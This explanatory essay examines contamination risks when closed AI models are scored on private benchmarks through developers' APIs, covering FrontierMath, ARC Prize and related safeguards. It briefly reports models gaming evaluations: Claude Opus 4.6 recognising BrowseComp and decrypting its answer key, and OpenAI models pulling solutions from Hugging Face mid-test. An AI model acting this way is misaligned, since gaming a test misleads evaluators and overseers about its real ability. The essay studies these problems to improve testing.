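# Can private AI benchmarks stay uncontaminated when closed models are tested through their developers' systems?

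## How closed models are tested on private questions, and the three views of it

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Cruz and Aji (2026) observe in *LLM Olympiad* that benchmark rankings now influence which models companies deploy, which safety claims people believe and where research money goes.

All of this assumes that the model works out its answers during the test, but it may have learned them beforehand. Language models learn from vast amounts of text, much of it from the web, and a published benchmark is likely to be included. Contamination means that test questions or answers have entered a model's training or tuning, so that its score overstates its ability. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming site Codeforces but none out of ten recent ones. *Public AI Benchmarks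 Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, cites this result as a sign of memorisation. Overfitting is a broader fault, in which a model does well on a test by adapting to its particular questions or format, without the general ability that the test should measure.

The usual remedy is to withhold the questions, or at least the answers, from the companies whose models will be tested. This is easy when a developer publishes its model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that the model runs on), because testers can then run the model on their own computers. The strongest models are mostly closed. Their weights stay with the developer, and outsiders can only send inputs and read outputs, usually through an API, the developer's online interface. Testers therefore have to send their questions to the company whose model they are grading. Truong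 and colleagues compare this with the SAT, the American college entrance test, whose questions are also secret. Students remember little of the test afterwards, but an API call gives the developer the full text of every question, which it may log, store or accidentally use in later training.

Sending the model to the tester would solve the problem, but developers guard their weights because they are costly property and a security risk. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, know of no case in which a developer gave an outside tester a leading model's weights in readable form to protect a benchmark. So each side has something it will not show the other, which *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) calls the problem of mutual privacy.

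### Who runs the test

In the simplest arrangement, the developer runs the test and announces the score. In December 2024 OpenAI reported that its new reasoning model, o3, had solved about 25% of FrontierMath, a set of hard and mostly unpublished mathematics problems. The research group Epoch AI had written the problems on commission from OpenAI but had not yet checked the figure. Anyone who relied on it had to trust OpenAI about whether the model had already seen any of the problems, how many attempts it had and what settings were used.

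Alternatively, an outsider can keep the answers, send the questions through the API and mark the responses. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that publishes puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few coloured grids, tested o3 this way in the same month, as its *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes. The developer receives the questions but not the answers, so the result is sound only if the developer does not train on those questions. *TRUCE* (2024), an early proposal for private benchmarking, therefore labelled the arrangement "trusted model owner". ARC Prize calls the tasks it uses this way its semi-private set.

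The tester also has to trust that the API is running the advertised model. Cruz and Aji point out that a developer can change a model during the test, or route requests through components unknown to outsiders. A developer may do this without intending to deceive anyone. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safety filters diverted some prompts to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, testers who used Anthropic's coding tool had to search separate logs to learn which model had answered.

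In the newest arrangement, an outsider runs the test and neither side can read the other's material. The developer loads the model and the tester loads the questions into a secure enclave, a processor that encrypts the data it is working on so that even the machine's operator cannot read it. The enclave can also prove which software it is running. The results go only to parties that both sides have agreed on. Trask and colleagues report the first such test of a company's proprietary model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, against another organisation's closed benchmark.

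### How a score goes wrong

A score can mislead in at least five ways, and not all of them involve a leak.

- The developer owns the questions or can see them. OpenAI owns the 300 problems it commissioned for FrontierMath and can read the solutions to all but a holdout set of 50, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*.
- The developer stores API traffic and later trains on it. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (2024) warns that researchers can contaminate a clean model merely by testing it, if the developer uses customers' conversations to improve it.
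- The developer trains the model on public look-alikes. Before ARC Prize gave o3 its unpublished puzzles, OpenAI had trained the model on 75% of the published training ones.
- The developer tries many versions and publishes the best. One company ran 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes, and then published the top scorer, as Trask and colleagues recount.
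- The model finds the answers during the test. Claude Opus 4.6 recognised that it was taking BrowseComp, a test of web research, and decrypted the answer key, an incident recorded in OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026).

Look-alike questions can spoil a private test even if its own questions have never leaked. ARC Prize publishes its public tasks for anyone to use, so training on them breaks no rule. But *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's paper on its latest benchmark, explains how a developer could ask a model to invent more puzzles of the same type, have it solve them, check the solutions automatically, train on the reasoning that worked, and repeat. After millions of such puzzles, little in the private ones is new to the model, so it has much less need to adapt.

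The foundation believes that something like this has happened to its first two benchmarks, whether on purpose or not. Its evidence is a passage of reasoning by Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received the puzzles as grids of numbers, and the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours the numbers stand for, yet the model wrote of "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which matches ARC's own colour code. This is good evidence that the training data included plenty of ARC material, but much weaker evidence of a deliberate campaign. *PotARCin* (2026) treats exposure to the public tasks as likely across leading models and uses 50 new puzzles, written by hand, to get around it.

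A model with web access can look up answers during a test, which is mainly a danger to published benchmarks. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) ranks levels of exposure, from a search result whose address only names the benchmark to a page that contains both the question and its answer. The effect on a score can be small. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic flagged 11 "unintended solutions" in one BrowseComp configuration and reran those problems with the leaking pages blocked. The model still solved eight of them, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. With private questions, the risk is that a search query could expose them on the web, so ARC Prize turns off web search when it tests a model.

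### Three views of what is good enough

ARC Prize and Epoch AI have both tested closed models on the assumption that agreements, withheld answers and monitoring give enough protection. One argument for this view is that contamination also harms developers. A company that has trained a new model needs to know whether it is better than the last one, and a contaminated test would mislead it too. Its customers bring problems that appear in no benchmark, and they will notice if a model does well only on the test. ARC Prize requires a commercial API to earn more than $10 million a month to qualify for its verified leaderboard, because it reasons that a business of that size is under pressure to make models that generalise.

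The risks of cheating would also outweigh the benefit. Several employees would have to help or keep quiet, any of them might talk, and the company would gain only a better score on one benchmark among many. ARC Prize says it may remove the results of a company that targets its private tasks, announce the removal, and ban the company permanently.

Benchmark makers do not rely on goodwill alone. ARC Prize requires zero data retention, which means the developer agrees not to store the inputs and outputs of a customer's API calls. It also monitors the gap between scores on public and semi-private tasks for signs of exposure, and releases a new version of the benchmark roughly every year, so a leak would become much less useful over time. Epoch AI withholds the solutions to some problems even from the company that paid for them.

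On this view, a slightly uncertain independent score is also much better than none. In June 2026 ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic insisted on keeping prompts for 30 days. The refusal protected the questions, but if every tester refused whenever the terms were imperfect, no outsider would check the most capable models, and the public would have only the companies' own figures.

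Critics of the FrontierMath arrangement, and later Trask and colleagues, reply that a promise not to train on test questions does little to prevent a company from doing so by accident. Prompts reach the developer in plain text and may then pass through logs, safety filters, debugging tools and contractors, so a copy could end up in a training set without anyone deciding to put it there. When it emerged that Epoch AI had only a verbal agreement with OpenAI not to train on the problems, some people urged Epoch AI to get the promise in writing. One contributor to the benchmark doubted that this would help much, questioning how anyone would check and suggesting that people often train on data without noticing.

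Outsiders cannot inspect a closed model's training data, and a high score looks the same whether ability or memory produced it. Once a model has trained on a question, the tester cannot remove it from that model or from later models that learn from the same data, and months of expert work may be useless as a test. This objection does not depend on a proven case of a developer training on private questions from its API logs, and Trask and colleagues offer none. They cite a 2024 study that found strong signs of leakage in about half of 31 models, but that study covered benchmarks that anyone could download.

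An honest developer loses as well, since it has no means of proving that its score is clean. Trask and colleagues therefore want the hardware to make reading the questions impossible, which would leave much less to promise. (Many of them work for Google, whose model they tested, or for OpenMined, which makes the software they used.)

Both of these positions assume that a good test stays secret. Cruz and Aji disagree, arguing that secrecy hides the tester's mistakes along with the questions. Their example is GSM8k, a public set of school mathematics problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B made the same number of errors on the original set. Because the questions were public, other researchers were able to remove the faulty problems, and on the corrected version Llama made eight times as many errors as Claude. If GSM8k had been private, outsiders could not have checked the questions, and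 the two models might still appear tied.

On this view, secrecy only delays contamination. Developers learn the format of a private test even if they never see its contents, and they can still try versions in private and disclose the flattering results. ARC Prize's experience with look-alikes fits this view rather well. Cruz and Aji propose keeping the questions secret only until the test is over. Organisers would collect new problems without revealing even their type beforehand, and developers would commit to one version of each model. The organisers would then run every entry once through the same harness (the software around a model during a test, which sets its tools, memory and prompts) and afterwards publish the problems and scoring code for anyone to check. Problems that nobody has yet solved also suit this view, since there is no answer to leak.

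The proposal is weaker for closed models, because their developers would still receive the questions during the event. Cruz and Aji accept this and would report closed-model results separately, as less certain than results from models the organisers run. They also present the event as an addition to existing benchmarks, which would continue as before.

Few organisations hold only one of the three views. ARC Prize relies on agreements but acknowledges that "limited leakage over time" is possible, and it regularly replaces its benchmark partly because it believes secrecy weakens the longer a benchmark is in use. It also keeps another set of tasks off commercial APIs entirely. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes this set as free from leakage in theory. Truong and colleagues would keep the questions private but publish what the test measures and the evidence that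 it does so.

The disagreement is about whether it matters that a developer pays for the questions or can read them, whether questions sent through a developer's API can stay private, and who should control the test and the score the public sees.

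## Does it matter if a developer pays for the questions and can read them?

Epoch AI launched FrontierMath in November 2024 and presented it as an answer to contamination. More than 60 mathematicians had written the problems, and no model could solve more than 2% of them. The first four versions of the benchmark's paper did not mention OpenAI. On 20 December OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 25.2%, and that day Epoch AI posted a fifth version of the paper with a footnote thanking OpenAI "for their support in creating the benchmark", as The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* recounts.

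The footnote left out that OpenAI could read most of the problems and solutions. This became public in January 2025, after a user called "meemi" wrote on the forum LessWrong that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and that many contributors had not known. Epoch AI had told contributors to keep the problems out of email and online editors to prevent leaks. Meemi believed most of them thought that only Epoch AI would ever run the test. Carina Hong, a doctoral student in mathematics at Stanford, then reported that six mathematicians who had contributed substantially were unaware that OpenAI would have exclusive access. Most of the six were unsure whether they would have taken part if they had known.

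Some contributors objected partly because they worried about the dangers of AI and thought they were helping to build a warning system. A benchmark that an outsider runs once on each new model can provide that warning, but a developer that holds the problems can also use them to improve its models. Others were less surprised. One mathematician wrote in a reply to *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* that they had guessed early on that the sponsor was an AI company, probably OpenAI. They drafted an email withdrawing from the project but never sent it, and later thought that staying had been right.

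Epoch AI apologised. Tamay Besiroglu, one of its leaders, wrote that it should have pushed harder for the right to tell the mathematicians. Besiroglu said the contract barred Epoch AI from disclosing who was paying or that OpenAI could see much of the data. In an official clarification a few days later, however, Epoch AI wrote that it had been free to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, and had needed permission only to disclose OpenAI's involvement publicly. Both accounts could be true if Epoch AI could mention a sponsor without naming it, and Besiroglu did say that some mathematicians had heard that much. Epoch AI did not say in the clarification whether it could have told them that the sponsor would receive their solutions, which many of them would have wanted to know.

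Besiroglu described the holdout set as an existing safeguard, but Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, pointed out that the team was still writing it. So when OpenAI announced its 25% score, nobody had a set of withheld problems to check it against.

In its defence, Epoch AI said that good problems are expensive and that it had approached several funders before OpenAI agreed to pay. The investor Nat Friedman had funded a pilot. The contract let Epoch test any company's model on the problems and publish the results, but Epoch needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

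Later arrangements suggest that the terms matter more than the payment. When xAI paid Epoch AI to test its Grok 4 model in 2025, Epoch AI signed no confidentiality agreement, kept the right to publish its findings, and reported a score of 2% on the hardest problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* discloses the payment next to the score. On its *FrontierMath* page for unsolved problems, Epoch AI commits to giving no company exclusive access.

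### What OpenAI could have done with the problems

OpenAI's Nat McAleese denied that the company had used FrontierMath at all to develop o3, in a statement reproduced on the Effective Altruism Forum by a user called bruce. McAleese said that OpenAI downloaded the problems long after freezing o3's training data, and looked at the results only after choosing which version of the model to announce. This is plausible because only six weeks separated the launch of FrontierMath from the announcement of o3, though OpenAI may have received some problems before the launch.

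A developer can benefit from a benchmark without training on it, by using it to choose which version of a model to keep. Developers try many small changes to a model and keep those that raise its test scores. If FrontierMath is one of the tests they use, the version they keep will tend to be one that happens to suit FrontierMath. *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* describes a related use. Some reasoning systems rely on a second model to judge each step of an argument, and hard problems with full solutions are useful for testing that second model. OpenAI's verbal promise to Epoch AI covered only training and would not obviously have prevented either use.

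One reply to that post doubted that access gave OpenAI much, since it could have set aside some of its own training problems for the same purpose or quickly hired mathematicians. That is a fair answer to the worry about speeding up AI development, but a weaker one to the worry about the score, because tuning a model on FrontierMath biases its FrontierMath result in a way that tuning on the company's own problems does not. McAleese's denial, if true, rules out such tuning for o3 and its predecessor o1, but it did not cover later models, and OpenAI has kept its access since.

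Glazer thought the 25% was genuine and that OpenAI had no incentive to lie about it, but said Epoch AI could not vouch for the figure until it had tested the model itself. The economist Paul Romer found this naive in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*. He argued that a scientist caught lying loses a career, while a technology company may need a false claim to hold up only until it has an unbeatable lead. Romer also dismissed the planned holdout set, for which OpenAI would receive the problems without the solutions, because if Epoch AI could find mathematicians to solve them, OpenAI could too.

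The second objection is stronger than the first. A wish for market dominance is a motive, but it is not evidence that OpenAI acted on it. Withholding only the solutions does protect against less than withholding everything. It stops a solution file from entering the training data by accident, but it does little against a company determined to prepare for the test. Romer also predicted, wrongly, that OpenAI would never let Epoch AI assess o3 independently.

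### Why Epoch AI measured 10% and OpenAI 25%

Epoch AI tested the public release of o3 in April 2025 and measured a score of about 10% (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3*). OpenAI had announced 32% for the smaller o3-mini, but Epoch AI measured 11%.

The two tests of o3 differed in several ways. OpenAI's December figure came from a then-unreleased version. Epoch AI adds that OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness or more computing power per problem. Epoch AI's own harness was fairly strict at the time. Until November 2025, it let a model read and write at most 100,000 tokens (pieces of text, often parts of words) on each problem, and models were increasingly reaching that limit. The limit is now a million tokens.

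The two organizations also used different problem sets: OpenAI an early set of 180, and Epoch AI a later one of 290. A larger share of easy problems would raise a score considerably, because about a quarter of FrontierMath was at the level of school mathematics olympiads, while the hardest quarter could occupy an expert for weeks. But the choice of problems cannot explain the whole difference in scores, so the model, the harness or the computing power must have made some difference too. Even if the 290 included nearly all of the original 180, and o3 still solved a quarter of those and none of the others, it would have solved about 45 of the 290, or 15%, which is well above 10%.

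Contamination is a poor explanation for o3's drop from 25% to 10%. OpenAI had the solutions to most of the problems in both sets, and a model that had memorised them would not need long reasoning or a clever harness to reproduce them, so it should have done well in Epoch AI's test too. This does not prove that the 10% was free of contamination. A model with slight exposure to the problems could have scored 10% where an unexposed one would have scored 8%, and nobody could tell this from the two published figures.

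### Comparing problems OpenAI has seen with problems it has not

A better check is for one tester to give the same model both kinds of problem under the same conditions, as Epoch AI has done for several of OpenAI's later models. Epoch sorts FrontierMath by difficulty into Tiers 1–3, which run from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4, which contains research problems.

OpenAI has access to a larger share of FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3 than of Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In Tiers 1–3, OpenAI has all 290 unpublished problems and the solutions to 237 of them, so Epoch AI withholds 53 solutions. In Tier 4, OpenAI has 28 of the 48 unpublished problems with their solutions, and Epoch AI withholds both the problems and the solutions for the other 20. The table combines that announcement with two earlier ones from Epoch AI, *FrontierMath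 Tier 4* for GPT-5 Pro and *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* for GPT-5.2 Pro.

| Model | Part of FrontierMath | Solved where OpenAI has the solutions | Solved where Epoch AI withholds them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro (two runs combined) | Tier 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
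| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

All three models did better on the withheld problems in Tier 4, the opposite of what contamination would produce. Epoch AI concluded from the GPT-5.2 Pro result that there was "no evidence of over-fitting".

That is correct, but it is weaker than evidence that there was none. If the two groups of problems were equally hard, chance would produce a gap as wide as GPT-5.2 Pro's only about three times in a hundred. More likely, the 20 withheld problems are easier, at least for models like these. In that case the comparison could hide contamination. For example, if a model with no exposure would have solved 50% of the withheld problems and only 5% of the others, a score of 18% on the others would reflect a large unfair advantage. The three models are also not three independent tests, because each tends to solve the problems that earlier ones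 solved. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of the 13 Tier 4 problems that any model had solved before it.

In Tiers 1–3 the gap runs the other way. GPT-5.4 Pro did ten points better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has. Epoch AI notes that this is not statistically significant, and it is worth working out how much that leaves open. GPT-5.4 Pro solved half of the problems overall. For two groups of 237 and 53 problems with a common success rate of 0.5, the standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of a gap due to chance, is

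√(0.5 × 0.5 × (1/237 + 1/53)) ≈ 0.076,

or 7.6 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the observed ten points, so it runs from roughly −5 to +25. Zero lies inside it, so the result does not show contamination. But it is also compatible with an advantage of 15 or 20 points, which would matter a great deal in a comparison with a rival's model.

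A larger holdout set would have helped only a little. If Epoch AI had withheld half of the 290 solutions, the margin of error would still have been about ±11.5 points. FrontierMath is too small for a single run to detect modest contamination.

A fairer comparison would include a model from a company that has never had the solutions. If one of Google's models also scored ten points higher on the 237 problems than on the 53, the 237 would probably be easier, which would be enough to explain OpenAI's gap. If Google's model did equally well on both groups, exposure would become a more likely cause. A better test would therefore be to subtract the rival's gap from OpenAI's. Random error would remain, and two models can have different mathematical strengths, so several rivals would be better than one. Epoch AI could do this with results it already has. For instance, it ran Google's Gemini 3 Pro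 on the same problems and published totals of 38% for Tiers 1–3 and 19% for Tier 4, but its three announcements give separate scores for the two groups of problems only for OpenAI's models.

Even this comparison would miss any advantage OpenAI gained from the questions alone. OpenAI has the text of every problem in Tiers 1–3. If it had people solve them or trained on similar problems, any gain would raise its score on both groups and leave no gap. Tier 4 is better protected, although the withheld questions still reach OpenAI's computers whenever Epoch AI tests an OpenAI model.

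### Errors in the answer key

All of these scores came from a faulty test. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The second version, released on 12 June, corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, a total of 42%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Earlier human reviews had suggested that about one problem in 20 needed correcting, according to the marketing agency Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026).

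Secrecy helped the errors last for 19 months, much as Cruz and Aji would expect. Only the contributors, Epoch AI and OpenAI could check the problems, whereas thousands of mathematicians could have checked a public set. Secrecy is not the whole explanation, since Epoch AI says the error rate is similar to that of ImageNet, a well-known public collection of labelled photographs. But outsiders could examine ImageNet's labels and publish corrections.

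The mistakes changed the scores far more than the ranking. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes similar rankings on the new version and higher scores for all models. Digital Applied, drawing on several leaderboards, puts OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at about 35% on the old Tier 4 and 72.5% on the new one. The corrections could account for nearly all of that increase. A score of 35% means the model solved 17 of 48 problems. If it had failed all seven of the problems that Epoch AI removed, and then received credit for all 12 that Epoch AI corrected, it would have solved 29 of 41, or 71%. The errors had also skewed Epoch AI's own forecasting. In October 2025, *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* estimated what share of the problems existing models could solve with repeated attempts, before Epoch AI knew that many of the official answers were wrong.

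The faulty answers also provide some evidence about contamination. A model that had memorised the old answer key would have repeated its mistakes and lost ground to its rivals once Epoch AI corrected them. GPT-5.5 gained ground instead, which counts against wholesale memorisation of the answers, though a model could still have learned useful methods from the worked solutions.

Privileged access did not keep OpenAI in the lead either. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the corrected Tier 4 and GPT-5.5 about 75%. Anthropic had no access to the problems through Epoch AI's contract. Later in 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced a score of 97.6%, or 40 of the 41 unpublished problems. The model therefore failed at most one of the problems withheld from OpenAI, so comparing its results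 on seen and withheld problems would show almost nothing. It also helped prove a result that no answer key contained, that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by at most 186, when the best earlier bound was 240.

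## Can questions sent through a developer's API stay private?

OpenAI received FrontierMath under a contract, whereas ARC Prize's semi-private puzzles reach the company only through its API. In December 2024 ARC Prize gave o3 100 semi-private puzzles and 400 public ones, at two levels of computing power chosen by OpenAI. ARC Prize reported these scores:

| Computing power | 100 semi-private puzzles | 400 public puzzles |
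|---|---|---|
| Lower (6 attempts per puzzle) | 75.7% | 82.8% |
| Higher (1,024 attempts per puzzle) | 87.5% | 91.5% |

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from earlier that year, had scored 5%. Critics objected to o3's result because OpenAI had trained this version on most of ARC's public training puzzles, which are separate from the 400 in the table. They argued that ARC is supposed to measure how well a system adapts to unfamiliar problems, and that o3 had already practiced extensively on similar ones. Defenders answered that ARC Prize publishes those puzzles for training, and that knowing the format does not reveal the rule behind a new puzzle. When ARC Prize published the scores, it had not tested the same model without this training, which would have shown how much the training helped.

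The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 did much worse. It scored 41% on the semi-private puzzles at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). OpenAI said it had not trained the released model directly on ARC, which may explain some of the drop. But OpenAI also told ARC Prize that this was a different model, tuned for chat and with less computing power available, and any of these changes could have lowered the score. The 53% may slightly understate the model's ability, because ARC Prize marked seven puzzles wrong when the model returned no answer. Even with all seven right, it would have scored only 60%.

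Neither result suggests that the semi-private puzzles had leaked, but ARC Prize had sent them to OpenAI repeatedly. In the April test alone, it submitted each puzzle six times because it tested two models at three reasoning settings.

### What ARC Prize's safeguards can catch

ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* requires zero data retention. If the developer keeps its word, no test data remains for training later models, but ARC Prize cannot inspect the developer's servers to check.

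In November 2025 ARC Prize announced donations from five AI labs towards its third benchmark, ARC-AGI-3. Under its policy, it names its donors and gives them no access to unpublished puzzles and no say over what it tests or when it publishes. Board members and staff with a personal interest in a lab must stay out of decisions about that lab's results. These terms are much better than the ones Epoch AI first accepted from OpenAI, and they let readers judge whether money might have influenced a result, but they cannot reveal whether puzzles have leaked.

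Releasing a new version roughly every year gives more protection against leaks. The released o3 scored under 3% on the second ARC benchmark, so anything it had learned about the first was of little use there. The drop is not evidence of contamination, because the second benchmark is harder by design. But models can now come close to a perfect score on a new version within a year. ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, and by mid-November OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each had a model above 97% on it, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

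Only one of the safeguards, tracking the gap between public and semi-private scores, is meant to detect a leak. If the gap narrows over time, the semi-private puzzles may have been exposed.

This would catch a large leak but probably not a small one. If a model as good as o3 had memorised ten of the 100 semi-private puzzles, its score would rise by only about 2.4 points, because it would have solved about three-quarters of those ten anyway. Nobody would notice a rise that small, since the gap between a group of 100 puzzles and a group of 400 has a standard error of about 4.7 points. If half of the semi-private puzzles had leaked, the score would rise by about 12 points. That would more than cancel the seven-point gap that o3 showed at the lower computing level, and ARC Prize would have good reason to investigate.

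The method also stops working when models approach a perfect score. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) lists results for each public puzzle. At its highest reasoning setting, the Anthropic model solved 395 of the 400 public puzzles in the first benchmark (98.75%) and scored 97.5% on the semi-private set. The gap has shrunk from seven points to about one, which would normally be a warning, but the gap can't be large when a model solves nearly everything.

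On the second benchmark, Opus 5 solved 115 of 120 public puzzles (96%) and scored 90.4% on the semi-private ones. A wider gap in this direction suggests that the semi-private puzzles haven't leaked, but it could also mean that the model overfitted to the public ones, since ARC Prize describes the two sets as closely matched in difficulty. When ARC Prize verifies independent researchers' entries on this benchmark, it expects the two scores to agree within three points. With so few puzzles, though, a gap of five or six points could be chance.

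This check can miss training on look-alike questions, because such training raises both scores. Opus 5 scored 30% on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026, nearly four times what OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had scored two weeks earlier. The Decoder suggests that Anthropic may have trained the model on similar puzzles, because the format was public by then. On Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 was statistically tied with two other models, Kimi K3 and Anthropic's own Claude Fable 5. These results are consistent with training for the format, which requires no leak, but one other benchmark is limited evidence.

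### Why Anthropic kept the prompts for 30 days

In June 2026, ARC Prize turned down Claude Fable 5 because of Anthropic's data retention rule. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the rule exists because some misuse only becomes visible across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through, and a filter that checks each prompt once without storing it could miss the pattern. By default, no Anthropic staff can read the stored prompts and outputs. A small group of reviewers can open material that automated systems have flagged, and a log they cannot alter records each access.

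Storing a prompt for safety monitoring is not the same as training on it, and zero data retention is also only a promise. Storage still adds some risk, because the developer could mishandle the copy during the 30 days it is kept. For ARC's coloured grids, the extra risk was probably small. It would be greater for a private test of dangerous knowledge, because Anthropic may keep flagged prompts for longer than 30 days and let people read them. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly all of its biology and cybersecurity questions, so similar questions may well be flagged.

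Epoch AI did test Fable 5 on FrontierMath, and The Decoder reported that the model also scored 87% on Tiers 1–3. The retention rule applied to everyone who used the model, so unless Anthropic made an exception for Epoch AI, copies of the unpublished problems stayed in storage for a month. Epoch AI risked less than ARC Prize because OpenAI already had most of those problems. But Epoch AI withholds 20 Tier 4 problems from OpenAI, and these are useful because so few people have seen them.

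Business customers disliked the rule too. In September 2026 Anthropic began to relax it, as Willing reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (2026). A month earlier, OpenAI had announced that it would monitor its strongest models for misuse without keeping customers' prompts. But Anthropic had not fully dropped the requirement by November. According to its *Covered Models*, 30-day retention is still the default for Fable 5 and its successors. Eligible customers can have zero data retention for their own internal business applications, but only until Anthropic finishes introducing a system that lets them keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control.

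ARC Prize now lists scores for Fable 5 on its first two benchmarks (98.5% and 89.2%) and for the later versions 5.1 and 5.2. In June, it said it would publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions, and its policy still requires zero data retention from every company. Anthropic presumably agreed to that eventually, but the results page does not give the terms.

### Counting only the first attempt

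Scale AI tried to make such promises less important. The company sells training data to AI developers, and in 2024 it launched the SEAL leaderboards, which rank models on private questions written by its own experts. Scale said it would list a model only if its developer had not encountered the questions before. Under this rule, logging the questions and training on them would not improve the ranking of a developer's next model, because that model could not be listed using the same set.

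Scale's rule is sound, but following it takes a lot of work. ARC Prize's results include five separate OpenAI entries between July and November 2026. A tester who followed the rule strictly would have needed five sets of questions for OpenAI alone, all equally difficult so that the scores could be compared.

The doubts about SEAL concern Scale, whose customers include companies whose models it ranks. Because Scale writes both the test questions and training material, it could unintentionally produce training material that resembles the test questions. In June 2025 Meta, which also develops models, bought 49% of Scale for about $14 billion and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Scale replied that it was still independent and would continue to protect its customers' data. That reply, if one believes it, addresses the worry that Meta might see its rivals' data, but not Scale's conflict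 of interest in testing its own customers' models, which predates Meta's purchase and would remain if Meta sold its stake.

### How much would a leaked question help?

One copy of a test in a model's training data may have very little effect on its scores. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on web text mixed with between zero and 3,162 copies of the test questions and solutions from MATH, a public set of competition problems. Up to ten copies barely changed the scores. At around 100 copies the scores rose sharply, and at the highest numbers of copies the models solved almost every problem.

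The models had learned the text of the problems but not the mathematics. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the largest model's score fell to almost zero, no matter how many copies its training data had contained. Adding fresh training data also weakened the effect of contamination. *The Contamination Paradox* cites similar work by Bordt and colleagues, who found that contamination has little or no effect on models trained for as long as leading models usually are.

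This is good news for testers who use APIs, with some qualifications. The largest model in the experiment had 344 million parameters, far fewer than a leading commercial model, and larger models gained more from the same number of copies. These models could solve almost none of the problems without contamination, so the experiment cannot show how much a leak would help a model that can already partly solve them. A developer that trains on customers' prompts would also probably do so late in training, when less new data follows to dilute their effect.

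An API log, however, is a poorer source than the material in this experiment, because it contains the question and the model's answer but not the official solution. A developer that trained on its own model's wrong answers might make the next model worse. The number of copies could still grow, since testers resend the same puzzles for every new model and reasoning setting, but developers normally remove duplicate text before training.

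### Has a private question ever leaked this way?

There appears to be no documented case of a developer training a model on private test questions it received through its API. The strong evidence of contamination concerns tests that anyone could download.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) provides some of the clearest evidence of leaked test questions. The researchers tested four base models, which their developers had not yet tuned to follow instructions. They gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, and let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it word for word, including any answer options and the official answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, including a spelling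 mistake in the original. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%.

When the researchers marked every leaked question wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first place among the four models to last. This overcorrects, since ERNIE could surely have solved some of those questions without having been trained on them. But the matching rule undercounts leaked questions, because a model can benefit from training on a question that it cannot recite word for word.

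Another result in the same study comes closer to showing that private test material leaked. Terminal-Bench, a test for AI agents that work on a computer, checks their work against rules that the agents do not see. One task is to produce a piece of music in four-part harmony, with no instructions on how high or low each voice may go. When the researchers asked the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it gave all four vocal ranges from the hidden rules. While solving tasks normally, it mentioned what appeared to be hidden rules in 9 of 63 tasks, while its predecessor did so in only one. This strongly suggests that the rules had entered its training data. But the rules could have been published somewhere even though agents do not see them during the test, and the study does not trace them to API traffic.

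Other well-known cases also involve public material. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped supporting SWE-bench Verified, a public test made from real software bugs, partly because models had seen some of its problems in training. Gemini 3 could have learned ARC's colour code from the public puzzles alone. Models can also get answers during a test, as OpenAI models did in July 2026 when they obtained benchmark solutions from Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets.

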